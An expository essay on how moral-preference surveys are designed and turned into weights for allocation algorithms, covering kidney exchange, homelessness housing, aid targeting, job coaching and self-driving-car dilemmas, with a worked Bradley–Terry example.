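# Measuring moral preferences about algorithmic allocation: realistic and stylized scenarios

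## What a moral preference survey measures and what makes a scenario realistic

Moral preference elicitation means asking people to judge cases or principles to learn what they think a decision-maker should do. Designers of allocation algorithms, which rank or match candidates for something scarce, use it to find out how the public, doctors or patients would set priorities. The method raises three separate questions: whether people give the same answer twice, whether their answers match their choices when the consequences are real, and whether people accept the decisions of an algorithm that follows those answers.

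In a typical question, participants choose which of two patients should receive a kidney. Both would gain two decades of life from the transplant. Patient A has no dependent children, had two alcoholic drinks a day before the diagnosis, and has committed no serious crimes. Patient B has one dependent child, did not drink, and has committed two serious crimes. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), online participants chose Patient B in 59% of their answers to this question.

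This is a stylized scenario, a simplified case with two options, a few listed facts (called attributes) and outcomes that are certain. The format is a pairwise comparison, which *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), an interview study on kidney allocation, describes as a popular way to elicit moral preferences for AI. It is also a forced choice, because the respondent cannot declare a tie, ask for a lottery or refuse.

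A designer can learn very little from a single answer. Perhaps the child and the sobriety outweighed the two crimes for this respondent, or perhaps the respondent ignored the crimes. With choices across many pairs whose attributes vary, a statistical model can estimate a weight for each attribute. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, did this for kidney exchanges, in which patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors with one another. They asked each participant to imagine being responsible for a single kidney and to choose who should get it in each of the 28 possible pairs of eight invented patients. They then used the answers to adjust the priorities of the matching algorithm. This extrapolates from choices between two people to an algorithm that arranges swaps among many.

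### Judgements, rules, predictions and acceptance

"Patient B should get it" is a judgement about one case, and it is easy to read more into it than that.

A preference over rules is a view about what should count in general, for instance that criminal records should play no part in allocating organs. A person can hold that view and still choose patient A over patient B because of B's crimes. Freedman and colleagues asked both kinds of question in the surveys reported in *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020). They first asked 100 people which characteristics "morally ought" to set priorities, then asked 289 others to choose between pairs of patients. *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* (Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, 2021) gives a reason for asking both: people seem better at naming the features that matter than at reporting how much weight each should have when they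 conflict. That is a decent argument for using cases to find the weights, but the cases may reveal a weight on something that the same people say should not count. More pairwise comparisons will not settle which answer the designer should follow.

A prediction of one's own behaviour is different from a moral judgement. Boerstler and colleagues deliberately asked who *should* get the kidney, not who the participants would give it to. People can be poor at predicting what they would do. Wilson, Westgate and Aronson (2025), in *The Art of Experimentation in the Laboratory and Online*, give the example of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which an experimenter told participants to give a stranger what they believed were electric shocks. Had Milgram only described the set-up and asked people how far they would go, they would probably not have known, or not have admitted it. A moral judgement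 is not mistaken merely because the person who makes it would fail to act on it, so a mismatch between judgement and behaviour needs interpreting before anyone calls it an error.

Acceptance means approving of an algorithm's decisions, complying with them or using them, and these can differ too. Somebody may agree that B should have the kidney but object to software making the choice. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg note that the thought of AI making life-and-death choices between patients horrifies many people, who are much less troubled by AI that diagnoses disease. They also point out that a survey can show which features people think should matter, but not which ones should. This limit applies to every survey format.

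### Reliability and validity

A measurement is reliable if the same question, asked in the same circumstances, gets the same answer. For a repeated question with two options, one simple measure is response stability, the share of a person's answers that match their most frequent answer. Someone who picks the same patient eight times out of ten is 80% stable, and the lowest possible score is 50%. Psychologists routinely report this kind of test-retest reliability for their questionnaires. Boerstler and colleagues complain that most preference surveys for AI ask each question only once, so their test-retest reliability can't be calculated.

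A measurement is valid if the answer reflects what the researcher takes it to reflect. Reliability does not guarantee this. Suppose a respondent chooses the patient who did not drink ten times out of ten. The designer concludes that she holds drinkers responsible for their illness, and writes a penalty for fault into the algorithm. But she chose on prognosis, because she expects a drinker to start again and lose the new kidney. Her answer is reliable but does not measure blame. The algorithm will lower the priority of a former drinker with an excellent prognosis, which she never wanted. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg raise the same worry about age and current health, which may be stand-ins for life expectancy, and they suggest varying these attributes independently to find out which one affects the choices.

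Answers to the trolley problem, the most famous stylized scenario, may not measure the moral concern they are often taken to show. In Philippa Foot's 1967 original, the driver of a runaway tram must choose between a track with five workers on it and a track with one. Judith Jarvis Thomson later added the two best-known versions, in which a bystander can save the five by flipping a switch that sends the trolley towards one person, or by pushing a large man off a footbridge into its path. Psychologists call such cases sacrificial dilemmas and have often read a willingness to sacrifice the one as concern for the greater good. But antisocial traits such as psychopathy also predict that willingness, so a callous respondent could give the "greater good" answer every time. A contributor to the *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium* on moral dilemmas asks whether psychopaths are moral paragons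 or whether the dilemmas fail to measure what philosophers care about.

Validity also requires that respondents already have a preference for their answers to reflect. *Moral preference reversals* (2024) supports the view that people at least sometimes construct their moral judgements in response to the task in front of them, much as they do with consumer preferences. If so, people may have no settled view of how much weight child dependents should get, and two reasonable questions could produce different weights, each repeatable. The designer would then have to defend the choice of question as well as the arithmetic.

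### Three kinds of realism

An obvious remedy is to make the question more like the real decision. Psychologists distinguish several ways a question can resemble a decision, and the definitions here follow Wilson and colleagues.

Mundane realism is the extent to which the events in a study resemble those in participants' ordinary lives. Experimental realism is the extent to which a study involves participants, so that they take it seriously and are affected by it. Psychological realism is the extent to which a study sets off the same mental processes as situations outside it. A study can be high in one kind of realism and low in another. In a procedure called Cyberball, a participant plays an online game of catch with two supposed strangers, who are actually controlled by a computer program and after a while throw the ball only to each other. Hardly anyone encounters this situation in daily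 life, yet people find it intensely unpleasant and presumably feel much as they do when others exclude them elsewhere. Wilson and colleagues regard mundane realism as the least important of the three and psychological realism as essential.

The kidney question is hard to place in this scheme because the decision is real but almost no respondent has made it. Carron, Blanc and Brigaud (2022), in *Contextualizing sacrificial dilemmas within Covid-19 for the study of moral judgment*, draw on research about narratives to make finer distinctions. A story is plausible if it could happen, factual if something like it has happened, and typical if it resembles the audience's own experience. Choosing between transplant candidates is plausible and factual for everyone but typical only for a few professionals.

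More realism is not always better. A transplant surgeon told Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg about being woken at three in the morning with the news that a donor had died in a car crash. He had only a few minutes to decide which patient would get the kidney. He was groggy, had no time to read charts, and presumably liked some patients more than others. A survey that reproduced these conditions would measure how tired doctors choose. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg want an algorithm to predict what the surgeon would say if he were free of ignorance, confusion and bias, and a calm questionnaire is arguably better for that purpose.

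### Five features that can be more or less realistic

Five features of a scenario matter for allocation. A scenario can be realistic in one and stylized in the other four, so it helps to specify which features resemble the actual decision.

The options are what the respondent may choose. A hospital may have more than two candidates, and it could in principle draw lots. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg added a coin flip to their survey website, partly because respondents who use it when two patients seem equal show which differences they consider too small to matter.

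The information in a scenario is what the respondent knows and how certain it is. A questionnaire can use a simple figure such as "two decades gained", but doctors have only imprecise estimates of a patient's chance of dying within ten years, between ten and twenty, and so on. *Abstraction and Detail in Experimental Design*, by Brutger, Kertzer and colleagues, distinguishes "filler" details, such as a politician's favourite highway, from "charged" details, such as a previous occupation, which may themselves change the answer.

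Presentation is the form in which participants receive the facts, such as a list, a story, a film or a virtual room. Varying presentation alone is harder than it looks. Carron and colleagues point out that people who read a dilemma judge an act, while people in virtual reality perform it, so comparing the two formats changes the task as well as the medium.

A choice is consequential if it may be carried out and so affect someone or something. Participants in Boerstler and colleagues' study had no stake in the outcome, and no patient was waiting for it. Telling people that a scenario is real is a weaker step than making it real, and Brutger and colleagues treat whether a scenario is described as real as a separate dimension of abstraction.

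Finally, scenarios differ in the role they give the respondent, who may answer as an onlooker, the doctor in charge, a citizen setting policy or a patient on the list. Freedman and colleagues asked participants to answer as the person responsible for the kidney, whereas Boerstler and colleagues asked them to judge as onlookers. The latter caution that the answers of doctors or kidney patients might be unstable to a different degree and for different reasons.

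### The argument over simplified dilemmas

Much of the case for stylized scenarios rests on internal validity, meaning confidence that what the researcher varied caused the difference in answers. If two questions are identical except that patient B has two crimes in one and none in the other, the crimes explain any systematic shift in answers. Real case files almost never differ in only one respect. Stylized questions also make answers easier to compare, since every respondent can judge the same pairs, and they are short enough to fit dozens into a session. The number of possible comparisons is another reason to use them. Boerstler and colleagues counted 6,561 in their first study, which had four attributes, and 5,760,000 in their second, which had five attributes and finer gradations. Each participant saw 60 in a session.

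There are also moral reasons to leave facts out of a scenario. Most people whom Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg surveyed agreed that race, religion and wealth should not influence who gets a kidney, and respondents cannot act directly on these facts if the scenario omits them. Adding a photograph and a name would make the patient more lifelike but would also reintroduce some of those facts.

Wilson and colleagues take a more general defence from the psychologist Douglas Mook, which is that many experiments aim to test a theory, and an artificial setting can do that well. Harry Harlow gave infant monkeys a choice between a bare wire "mother" and one covered in cloth, and they clung to the cloth one even when the wire one held the milk. No monkey meets this choice in the wild, but the result still damaged the theory that infants attach themselves to whatever feeds them. The defence works less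 well for a designer who needs weights. Brutger and colleagues advise that a sparse design is better for showing that an effect exists, but a richer one may be better for learning how important it is relative to other considerations, which is what a weight describes. For example, a patient's two crimes may influence respondents strongly when they see only four facts, and much less when they see a full medical file.

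*Revisiting External Validity* (Bauman, McGraw and colleagues, 2014) makes the best-known case against sacrificial dilemmas. It argues that trolley studies probably have little external validity, which is the extent to which a result from a survey or experiment holds in the situation it is meant to describe. People find the dilemmas funny, and 63% of the students who read the footbridge version reported laughing at least a little. People also dispute the premises. They doubt that a man's body could stop a trolley, or they ask why the workers cannot step aside. In earlier experiments, this disbelief affected choices even among participants who had passed a check for it. Lastly, the dilemmas do not seem to engage ordinary moral reactions. People usually keep their distance from those who violate their moral convictions, but students are curious about a classmate who would push the man. In the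 paper's own test, the usual discomfort appeared only among the minority who found the scenarios relatively realistic.

An earlier version of *Revisiting External Validity* (Bauman, McGraw and Warren, 2012) also disputed the claim of experimental control. Variants of the trolley problem usually differ in several ways at once, so comparing them does not isolate a cause. This criticism of the trolley literature is fair, but it applies much less to kidney surveys that vary listed attributes systematically.

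Bauman and colleagues accept simplification in principle. They compare it to using fruit flies, which are useful for studying genetics because their DNA works like ours, but useless for studying bones. They also accept moral trade-offs, and the allocation of scarce medical resources is among the more believable settings they recommend. The kidney question follows this advice. It doesn't require anyone to believe anything absurd, and few people are likely to find it funny. Their objection still applies to how little information the question gives and to the absence of any consequence.

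How much that matters depends on what the designer wants to know. Wilson and colleagues judge trolley studies to be high in psychological realism if the aim is to learn what people consciously believe is justifiable, and low if the aim is to learn how they would act. By the same reasoning, a bare pairwise comparison may work quite well for learning who people think should get the kidney. It is a much weaker guide to what a surgeon would do, or to how a patient on the waiting list would react if the kidney went to someone else.

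## Which allocation decisions can be posed to people much as they occur

The kidney question is believable partly because hospitals have to choose between patients. Other allocation decisions lose more realism when a researcher turns them into a choice between A and B. Das (2022), in *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources*, groups organs, housing for homeless people and food donations together and connects them to work in political philosophy on "local justice", or how particular institutions share out scarce goods. These decisions have a common structure, but a survey can reproduce some of them much more closely than others.

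Four tests help to tell them apart:

- The real decision compares identifiable candidates on attributes that someone has recorded. If the actual choice is between two speeds or two budgets, respondents who choose between two people are answering a different question.
- Somebody has time to deliberate, so that a considered answer resembles the way the decision gets made.
- Somebody can estimate, at least roughly, what each option would lead to.
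- A rule can act on the answer. A weight on past drinking is useless to an algorithm that has no data on drinking, or whose operators will not use it.

Matching the time people would have in practice is easier than it looks, because the realistic respondent is usually somebody setting an algorithm's policy in advance. The surgeon who spoke to Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg had a few minutes at three in the morning, but a committee that writes an allocation policy may have months. *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem* (Davnall, 2019) makes the same point about cars, which have a split second to act while their designers can deliberate for as long as they like.

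The table gives rough verdicts on six domains. They are judgements, not measurements.

| Domain | Compares recorded candidates | Time to deliberate | Outcomes can be estimated | A rule can act on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organ transplants | Yes, but in a long list | Yes, for policy | Roughly | Yes, for attributes it uses |
| Pandemic triage | Yes, but patients keep arriving | Yes, if done beforehand | Roughly | Yes, if hospitals adopt one |
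| Housing for homeless people | Yes | Yes | Roughly, from past cases | Partly, since caseworkers have discretion |
| Humanitarian aid | Partly, since records are poor | Yes | Better on average than for one household | Yes, for ranking households |
| Job coaching | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Vehicle crashes | Rarely | Yes, for designers | Poorly | Hardly |

### Organs and hospital beds

Organ allocation can be posed to people much as it occurs because the candidates, their medical files and the shortage already exist. Roughly 100,000 people in the United States were waiting for a kidney when Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg wrote, and algorithms already help transplant centres to choose among them. A questionnaire can reproduce the scarcity, the candidates' ages and their time on the waiting list almost exactly, but it has to present how long each patient would live as certain when it isn't.

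Scenarios can also include attributes that kidney exchanges don't usually consider, which is a less obvious problem. Skorburg, Sinnott-Armstrong and Conitzer (2020), in *AI Methods in Bioethics*, give an example in which patient A is 34, has two dependents and used to have three alcoholic drinks a day, while patient B is 46, has one dependent and did not drink. According to Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, most kidney exchanges use medical compatibility, age, health, organ quality and waiting time. Of the three attributes that differ between these patients, only age is on that list. Surveys that include criminal records are even further from current practice.

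It can still be useful to ask about attributes that the current rule excludes. Many of the people whom Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg's team surveyed wanted transplant centres to consider dependents, violent crime and behaviour that caused the kidney disease, and a policymaker may want to know that. But these answers are evidence about whether to change the rule, not about what weights to use in the existing one. A designer also cannot always delete the unwanted attributes afterwards and keep the rest, because Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg expect moral considerations to interact. For example, people may see having five children as a reason to give a parent the kidney, but perhaps not if that parent has a conviction for child abuse. If respondents think like this, the weight they put on children depends on which other facts they were shown.

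Real rules also rank a whole list. In the United States, a composite allocation score, a weighted sum of attributes, orders the candidates for some donated organs. Judgments about pairs can be extended to a list if A's advantage over B stays the same whoever else is waiting. A weighted sum guarantees this because each candidate's score depends only on that candidate's own attributes. Respondents may not judge this way. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg suggest showing people nine patients at once to see whether an attribute suddenly matters more. They admit it might be hard to tell whether a shift came from confusion or from a reasonable sensitivity to context.

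Pandemic triage resembles transplant allocation in some respects. Skorburg and colleagues propose extending their method to scarce hospital beds and clinicians' time in critical care, but they do not test this. A survey could reproduce two patients' charts and a single free bed, but it would probably have to invent the moment when both patients need it. Transplant candidates are already waiting when an organ arrives, whereas in an epidemic the beds are already there and patients keep arriving, so a doctor may have to choose between a patient who is there now and one who might arrive later that night. With a new disease, the prognoses would also be guesswork for the first few weeks. A question about two simultaneous arrivals can still help a hospital decide what should count, but it leaves out whether to hold a bed in reserve.

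### Housing for homeless families

Researchers have come closest to using real files in studies of housing. For *Just Resource Allocation?* (2022), Kube, Das and colleagues trained a statistical model on administrative records of homeless services in St. Louis, Missouri. The model predicted whether a household would need services again within two years if it got a place in transitional housing, which is costly and comes with support, and if it got only emergency shelter. The researchers then asked 458 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, which of two households should get the single place in transitional housing.

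Two principles can conflict here. A vulnerability-oriented person gives the place to the household most likely to become homeless again if it gets only shelter, while an outcome-oriented person gives it to the household least likely to become homeless again if it gets the place. In one task, participants saw ten pairs of households for which these principles conflicted and chose one household from each pair. Half the participants read only facts such as household size, income and disability, and the other half also saw the model's predictions, labelled low, medium or high. In a later task everyone saw only the predictions, and Kube and colleagues classified people by their answers. Of the 179 who were not told what to aim for, 94 were consistently outcome-oriented, 67 were consistently vulnerability-oriented and 18 were neither.

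When participants saw only facts about the households, vulnerability-oriented and outcome-oriented people chose almost identically. On a scale from 0 to 10, where 10 means always choosing the better predicted outcome, they averaged 4.4 and 4.1, respectively. Among participants who also saw the predictions, the averages were 2.7 and 6.8. So realistic personal details alone were not enough for people's choices to reflect their principles. Many participants probably could not tell from a family's income and size which family was in more danger, and chose rather haphazardly.

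The predictions also seem to have changed some people's priorities. Kube and colleagues had randomly decided who would see predictions in the earlier tasks. Among participants who could be classified, 12 of the 35 who had seen no predictions were outcome-oriented, compared with 82 of the 126 who had seen some. This makes pre-existing preferences hard to measure, because people cannot apply their principles without estimates of the outcomes, but the estimates may push them towards caring about outcomes. It also complicates the comparison between the two types of participant, since the predictions helped to determine who was classified as which type.

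The pairs were less realistic than the households. Kube and colleagues checked how often the two principles would disagree about households drawn at random from their data. They would disagree 1.5% of the time with two households and three risk labels, 33.5% with the model's exact probabilities, and 63.1% with five households competing for the place. A survey that always presents a conflict is an efficient way to learn what people would do in one, but it doesn't show how often caseworkers face one, which depends heavily on the number of candidates. The three labels also made it hard to isolate another sensible principle, housing the household whose risk would fall the most.

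It is unclear whether a rule could act on the answers. American policy already tells communities to set priorities by risk, while evaluators often judge services by how many people return to homelessness, so institutions face conflicting pressures. Caseworkers also have discretion, but the participants were members of the public, overwhelmingly white and male. Kube and colleagues want to repeat the study with caseworkers. *A Human-Centered Review of Algorithms in Homelessness Research* (2024) raises the concern that people who mistrust an algorithm may tell the agency less about matters such as past trauma, and that qualities like resilience are hard to record at all. A vignette that presents every relevant fact correctly hides these gaps in the records.

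### Humanitarian aid

Bad records are a bigger problem in humanitarian aid. Nowak (2026), in *AllotNet*, reviews how well existing programmes find the people they mean to help. The Novissi programme in Togo ranked households using mobile-phone data to target the poorest 29%. Its rural evaluation found that it missed 53% of the households that qualified. Scoring households on observable signs of poverty would have missed about 37%, but that required a social registry, which Togo did not have. Survey questions that give each family's exact level of poverty leave out the difficulty that aid agencies struggle with most.

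Nowak's own project starts from a survey called Allot. A session has 27 dilemmas, takes about forty minutes and is available in six languages. Each possible beneficiary has a name and a sentence or two of history, and the numbers come from published field evidence. The budget never covers everyone. Participants answer in an assigned role. They can choose a beneficiary or group, or skip the question and give a reason. Some scenarios also let them split the money or refuse everybody. Allot shows the same dilemma in different forms with the numbers unchanged, and it changes the conditions partway through a session to see how people revise their choices.

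In several respects this is closer to aid work than a forced choice between two strangers. For instance, an agency can split its money among recipients, which a surgeon can't do with a kidney. But agencies have more options in practice. Nowak's planning software includes up to 81 possible packages for each household, which differ in how much of the shortfall they cover, how often and for how long they provide aid, and whether it comes as cash, vouchers or food.

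Allot cannot yet provide evidence about human preferences. The November 2026 paper reports results only for a simulated population. Nowak invented a set of moral preferences, generated 5.6 million sessions from them, and checked whether AllotNet, a statistical model of the choices, could recover them. This was a useful test of the software, and all sixteen planned checks passed. The only human data came from 46 trial sessions by 12 people, six of whom finished, and Nowak set this data aside as internal testing.

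The paper reveals a problem with acting on the survey answers. AllotNet scores every survey option on seven ethical criteria, which Nowak is keeping secret until 2030 so that future participants do not learn the scoring. To apply the weights derived from participants' answers to actual families, the software must calculate the same seven values from an ordinary intake form. Two of those values are identical for every household, so participants' views on those two criteria, however strong, cannot move any family up or down the queue.

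### Places in job coaching

Like a transplant centre, an employment agency with too few coaching places has named applicants and files on them, in this case their work history, and it does not have to decide in an emergency. A researcher could easily write pairs of applicants for people to choose between. In *Utility on the brain*, Kandul, Hertweck and Leicht-Deobald (2026) instead asked people to judge an algorithm's results for whole groups.

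The participants were 109 science and engineering students in Zurich. They saw one table for white job seekers and one for Black job seekers at a fictional American agency. Each table showed how many people the algorithm had predicted would find work after coaching, and how many actually would. The agency coached everyone with a positive prediction, which was 88% of the white job seekers and 67% of the Black job seekers. Among those who would find work if coached, 78% of the white job seekers and 69% of the Black job seekers received coaching. The students rated how fair this was, then chose one of four statistics as the right way to compare the groups.

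The scenario required two major departures from reality. Participants knew the true outcome for everybody, including people who never received coaching, and nobody could find a job without coaching. A real agency cannot observe what would have happened to the people it turned away, and some of them will find work on their own, so it is hard to tell who would benefit from a place.

Kandul and colleagues gave half of the students guidance. These students first decided who gains from coaching, and then whether to compare the groups as a whole or only the people in them who would find a job. The guided students ended up with different statistics from the others, but they did not rate the allocation as any more or less fair. The difference in statistics may be partly due to the design. Of the 55 guided students, 31 chose to compare only those who would find a job, against 17 of the 54 others.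 But whether guided students reached that choice depended only on which of two options they picked in the last step, so clicking at random would have sent half of them there. Kandul and colleagues acknowledge that the guided choices are as consistent with indifference as with evenly divided convictions.

A judgement about group tables may be the right measurement for a designer choosing a fairness constraint, but it doesn't help decide which applicant should get the last place.

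### Vehicle crashes and what imaginary cases can teach

The Moral Machine, an online experiment about self-driving cars, is the most famous preference survey in this field and probably the one least like the decisions it is about. It collected about 40 million choices about whom a car should spare in an unavoidable crash. *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024) describes a typical case, in which the car will kill a child if it stays on course and two women if it swerves.

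Almost everything that makes this a clear choice is invented. As *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* points out, the experimenters acknowledged that their scenarios assumed perfect recognition of the people involved and perfect prediction of who would die. Actual crashes depend on small differences in speed and angle, and most kill nobody. The two-way choice is also doubtful, because a car going slowly enough to choose carefully can usually avoid the dilemma, and one going too fast to stop may not have enough control to choose. Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, reports this objection and is willing to grant it for the sake of argument.

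Davnall goes further and argues that the dilemma has a solution, which is to brake in a straight line. If an obstacle is within the car's stopping distance, any swerve that avoids it must be sharp, and a sharp swerve may make the car lose its grip on the road. Braking in a straight line is therefore the least risky option, given how little information the car can have about its surroundings. Davnall quotes a Google engineer who said in 2016 that the answer is almost always "slam on the brakes". The argument covers crashes involving only one vehicle, and other moving vehicles complicate it.

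Most moral choices in driving are small and come before any crash. Brookings' *The Folly of Trolleys* describes a sequence of decisions under uncertainty rather than a single dramatic one. A car that gives a cyclist more room may move closer to oncoming traffic, and a car that slows down at every crossing delays its passengers. Each manoeuvre shifts a little risk from some people to others, usually without anyone knowing who they are. Researchers can portray such scenes quite realistically. In *Goodness behind a wheel*, Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026) used text and simulated video of ordinary traffic, but their participants judged whether a driver had behaved acceptably, not who should bear the risk.

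*Doubting Driverless Dilemmas* concludes that arguments based on crash dilemmas are too contrived to be of practical use and should not inform engineering or policy for driverless cars.

Keeling replies that a case can be informative even if it never occurs. Although no ideal gas exists, physicists use the ideal gas law because it describes well enough how pressure, volume and temperature are related in many real gases. Imaginary crashes might isolate moral considerations in a similar way. Suppose a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd. A self-driving car could brake and let the crash happen, or accelerate into the motorcyclist, killing one person but saving the pedestrians. If braking is permissible, minimising harm cannot be the only thing that matters, and the difference between killing and letting die, which also exists on real roads, may matter too.

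Keeling has an answer to the point about uncertainty as well. On the standard theory of choice under risk, a car should pick the action with the highest expected utility,

$$\sum_i cr(\omega_i)\,u(x_i),$$

where $cr(\omega_i)$ is how likely the car takes a possible situation to be and $u(x_i)$ is the moral value of what the action would lead to in that situation. Crash dilemmas tell us nothing about the probabilities. Keeling's claim is that they help to settle what belongs in $u$, and that it makes no sense to calculate expected utility before settling this.

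This works only if the values people place on outcomes that are certain also apply to risky ones, which Davnall denies. Davnall borrows an example from the legal scholar Barbara Fried, in which a city wants to build a stadium and construction carries a small chance of killing a worker. The city decides whether to build and how much to spend on safety, not how many lives a season of sport is worth. How much risk one may impose on somebody for other people's benefit is itself a moral question, and answers about deaths that are certain may not settle it.

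Paulo and colleagues offer a more modest defence. They argue that the contrast between people's answers to two similar cases can be informative, even if neither case is realistic. If large and varied populations respond to the same small change, the change probably matters to them. They leave open whether this defence succeeds, since it concerns thought experiments in ethics generally.

Keeling's argument seems right but limited. An imaginary crash can give a designer a reason to take some consideration into account, or to reject a theory that leaves it out. But the designer also has to decide how much further from a cyclist a car should drive when that brings it slightly closer to a lorry, and can't work that out from a respondent's choice between a child and two women.

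## How paired choices are turned into weights for an algorithm

Choices between pairs of kidney patients must be converted into numbers before an algorithm can use them. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* covers the whole process, from asking people what should count to simulating five years of transplants. The researchers present their work as a proof of concept and advise against using their weights in a real exchange, but the paper makes the assumptions behind each step unusually easy to see.

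### Choosing attributes and building patients

To choose which attributes to study, Freedman and colleagues described the kidney waiting list to 100 people on Mechanical Turk and asked each to name four attributes that an allocation policy should consider and four that it should not. Two researchers independently sorted the answers into categories, leaving out attributes such as medical compatibility that the American algorithm already used. Age came first, with 80 mentions in favour and 10 against. Next were aspects of health that people can control, such as diet and drug use (53 in favour, 5 against), and other aspects of health (44 in favour, 9 against). Dependents got only 18 mentions in favour and criminal records got 9, so the researchers kept the top three categories.

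These counts partly reflect which attributes came to mind. The instructions gave age as an example, which probably raised its total. The researchers also suspect that far more people would have approved of considering criminal records if asked directly. Later steps can't estimate a weight for an attribute that isn't on the list.

Each category then became one attribute with two possible values. Patients were 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before their diagnosis, and had either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. This gives eight patients and 28 pairs. Each of 289 new participants judged all 28 pairs in random order, which produced 8,092 choices. Half the participants saw each pair with the positions on the screen reversed. The survey took seven minutes on average, so people spent an average of at most about fifteen seconds on each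 pair.

| Age | Drinks before diagnosis | Other health problems | Share of comparisons won | Score estimated directly | Score from attribute weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 a month | None | 94.0% | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 30 | 1 a month | Skin cancer in remission | 76.8% | 0.236 | 0.291 |
| 30 | 5 a day | None | 63.2% | 0.103 | 0.132 |
| 70 | 1 a month | None | 56.1% | 0.070 | 0.089 |
| 30 | 5 a day | Skin cancer in remission | 43.5% | 0.036 | 0.038 |
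| 70 | 1 a month | Skin cancer in remission | 36.3% | 0.024 | 0.026 |
| 70 | 5 a day | None | 23.6% | 0.011 | 0.012 |
| 70 | 5 a day | Skin cancer in remission | 6.4% | 0.003 | 0.003 |

### From choices to weights

The scores come from the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians also use to rate players from the results of their matches. Each patient $i$ has a score $p_i$, and the probability that a respondent chooses patient $A$ over patient $B$ is

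$$P(A)=\frac{p_A}{p_A+p_B}.$$

Only the ratios between scores matter, so the researchers set the top score to 1. They illustrate the estimation with three imaginary patients, a, b and c. Out of 100 respondents for each pair, 63 choose a over b, 72 choose a over c, and 58 choose b over c. The best-fitting scores are 1.00, 0.57 and 0.40, which predict 64%, 71% and 59%. The fit isn't perfect because only two scores can be adjusted to match three percentages.

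Scores for whole patients are of little use once there are thousands of possible patients. The usual solution is to build each score out of weights for the attributes:

$$\ln\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}=\sum_k \beta_k\,(A_k-B_k).$$

Here $P(A)$ is the probability that the respondent chooses patient A, and $P(B)=1-P(A)$. The index $k$ runs over the attributes, $A_k$ and $B_k$ are the two patients' values on attribute $k$, and $\beta_k$ is its weight. The left-hand side is the natural logarithm of the odds. A weight of zero means the attribute makes no difference, and a negative weight means having more of the attribute counts against a patient.

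The weights in this study follow from the scores in the last column of the table. Suppose each attribute equals 0 for the value that respondents preferred and 1 for the other. Taking logarithms gives a weight of −2.42 for being 70, −2.03 for heavy drinking and −1.23 for skin cancer. (The published table lists the patients by popularity but seems to list these scores by the patients' profile numbers, which puts six of them beside the wrong patients. As printed, they break the additive model's rule that the score for two drawbacks equals the product of the scores for each drawback alone. Matching them by profile number restores the rule and makes heavy drinking count for more than skin cancer, as it did in the respondents' choices.)

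Now take two patients. A is 70, rarely drank and has no other illness. B is 30, had five drinks a day and has had skin cancer. The formula gives

$$\ln\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}=-2.42(1-0)-2.03(0-1)-1.23(0-1)=0.84.$$

The odds in favour of A are therefore $e^{0.84}$, or about 2.3 to 1, so the model predicts that 70% of respondents will choose the older patient. The directly estimated scores, which make no assumption about how attributes combine, predict 66%. The two methods also rank all eight patients in the same order, so adding the attribute weights describes the pooled answers fairly well.

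The scores measure how predictably people choose between patients, not how morally important it is to save each one. The top patient's score is more than four times that of an otherwise identical patient with a history of skin cancer. Freedman and colleagues point out that this doesn't make saving the first patient four times as important. If everyone thought the healthier patient had a slightly better claim, nearly everyone would choose that patient, and the gap between the scores would be enormous.

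### Putting the weights into the matching program

Suppose one patient in a kidney exchange has blood type A and a donor of type B, while two others have type B and donors of type A. The first patient can swap donors with either of the others, but not both. An unmodified program picks one of them for reasons unrelated to the patients, such as how its software searches for solutions.

The modified program first finds the largest number of patients who can receive a kidney, ignoring the survey. Then, among all the arrangements that reach this number, it picks the one whose patients have the highest total score. It therefore never chooses one transplant for a highly rated patient over two transplants for others. The researchers imposed this limit because nobody in the survey had compared different numbers of patients.

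To see what difference the weights made, the team simulated five years of daily matching 20 times with each program. Pairs entered and left the pool, and half of all proposed matches fell through. Both programs matched about 62% of pairs overall. The original program matched all eight kinds of patient at roughly this rate, while the modified one matched the most favoured kind nearly twice as often as the least favoured. Almost all the change affected pairs that are hard to match because the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB. Patients in other pairs had roughly the same high chance of a kidney under both programs.

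The researchers then replaced the scores with numbers that kept the eight patient profiles in the same order but almost erased the gaps between them, running from 1 down to 0.993 in equal steps. The results barely changed. Other weights with the same order also made little difference, so the order of the profiles mattered far more than the exact weights.

One would expect this if most ties are between one patient and another. The sizes of the weights can matter when a tie involves several patients. Under the original scores, one patient from the top row of the table and one from the bottom row together outweigh two from the second row (1.003 against 0.472). Under the evenly spaced numbers, the two from the second row weigh more (1.998 against 1.993). Such ties must have been rare in the simulation or mostly made little difference to its results.

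The finding is reassuring for a designer who has a short list of patient types and uses the ranking only to break ties, but less so when the attributes have many values, because the weights then determine the order. In the worked example, the 70-year-old ranks above the 30-year-old only because the penalty for age is smaller than the combined penalties for drinking and cancer. An age weight of −3.30 instead of −2.42 would put the 30-year-old first.

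### What an average effect leaves out

*The Moral Machine experiment*, by Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, used a different method to turn paired choices into numbers and was designed to measure nine preferences at once. Six concerned the species, number, sex, age, fitness and social status of the characters in the crash. The other three were about whether the car swerves or stays on course, whether it spares passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. Visitors to the website judged sessions of 13 dilemmas, each with one to five characters on either side. Twelve dilemmas focused on the character attributes, two for each, and one was completely random. The software randomised the other three attributes throughout. There were about 26 million possible dilemmas, so hardly anyone would have seen the same one twice.

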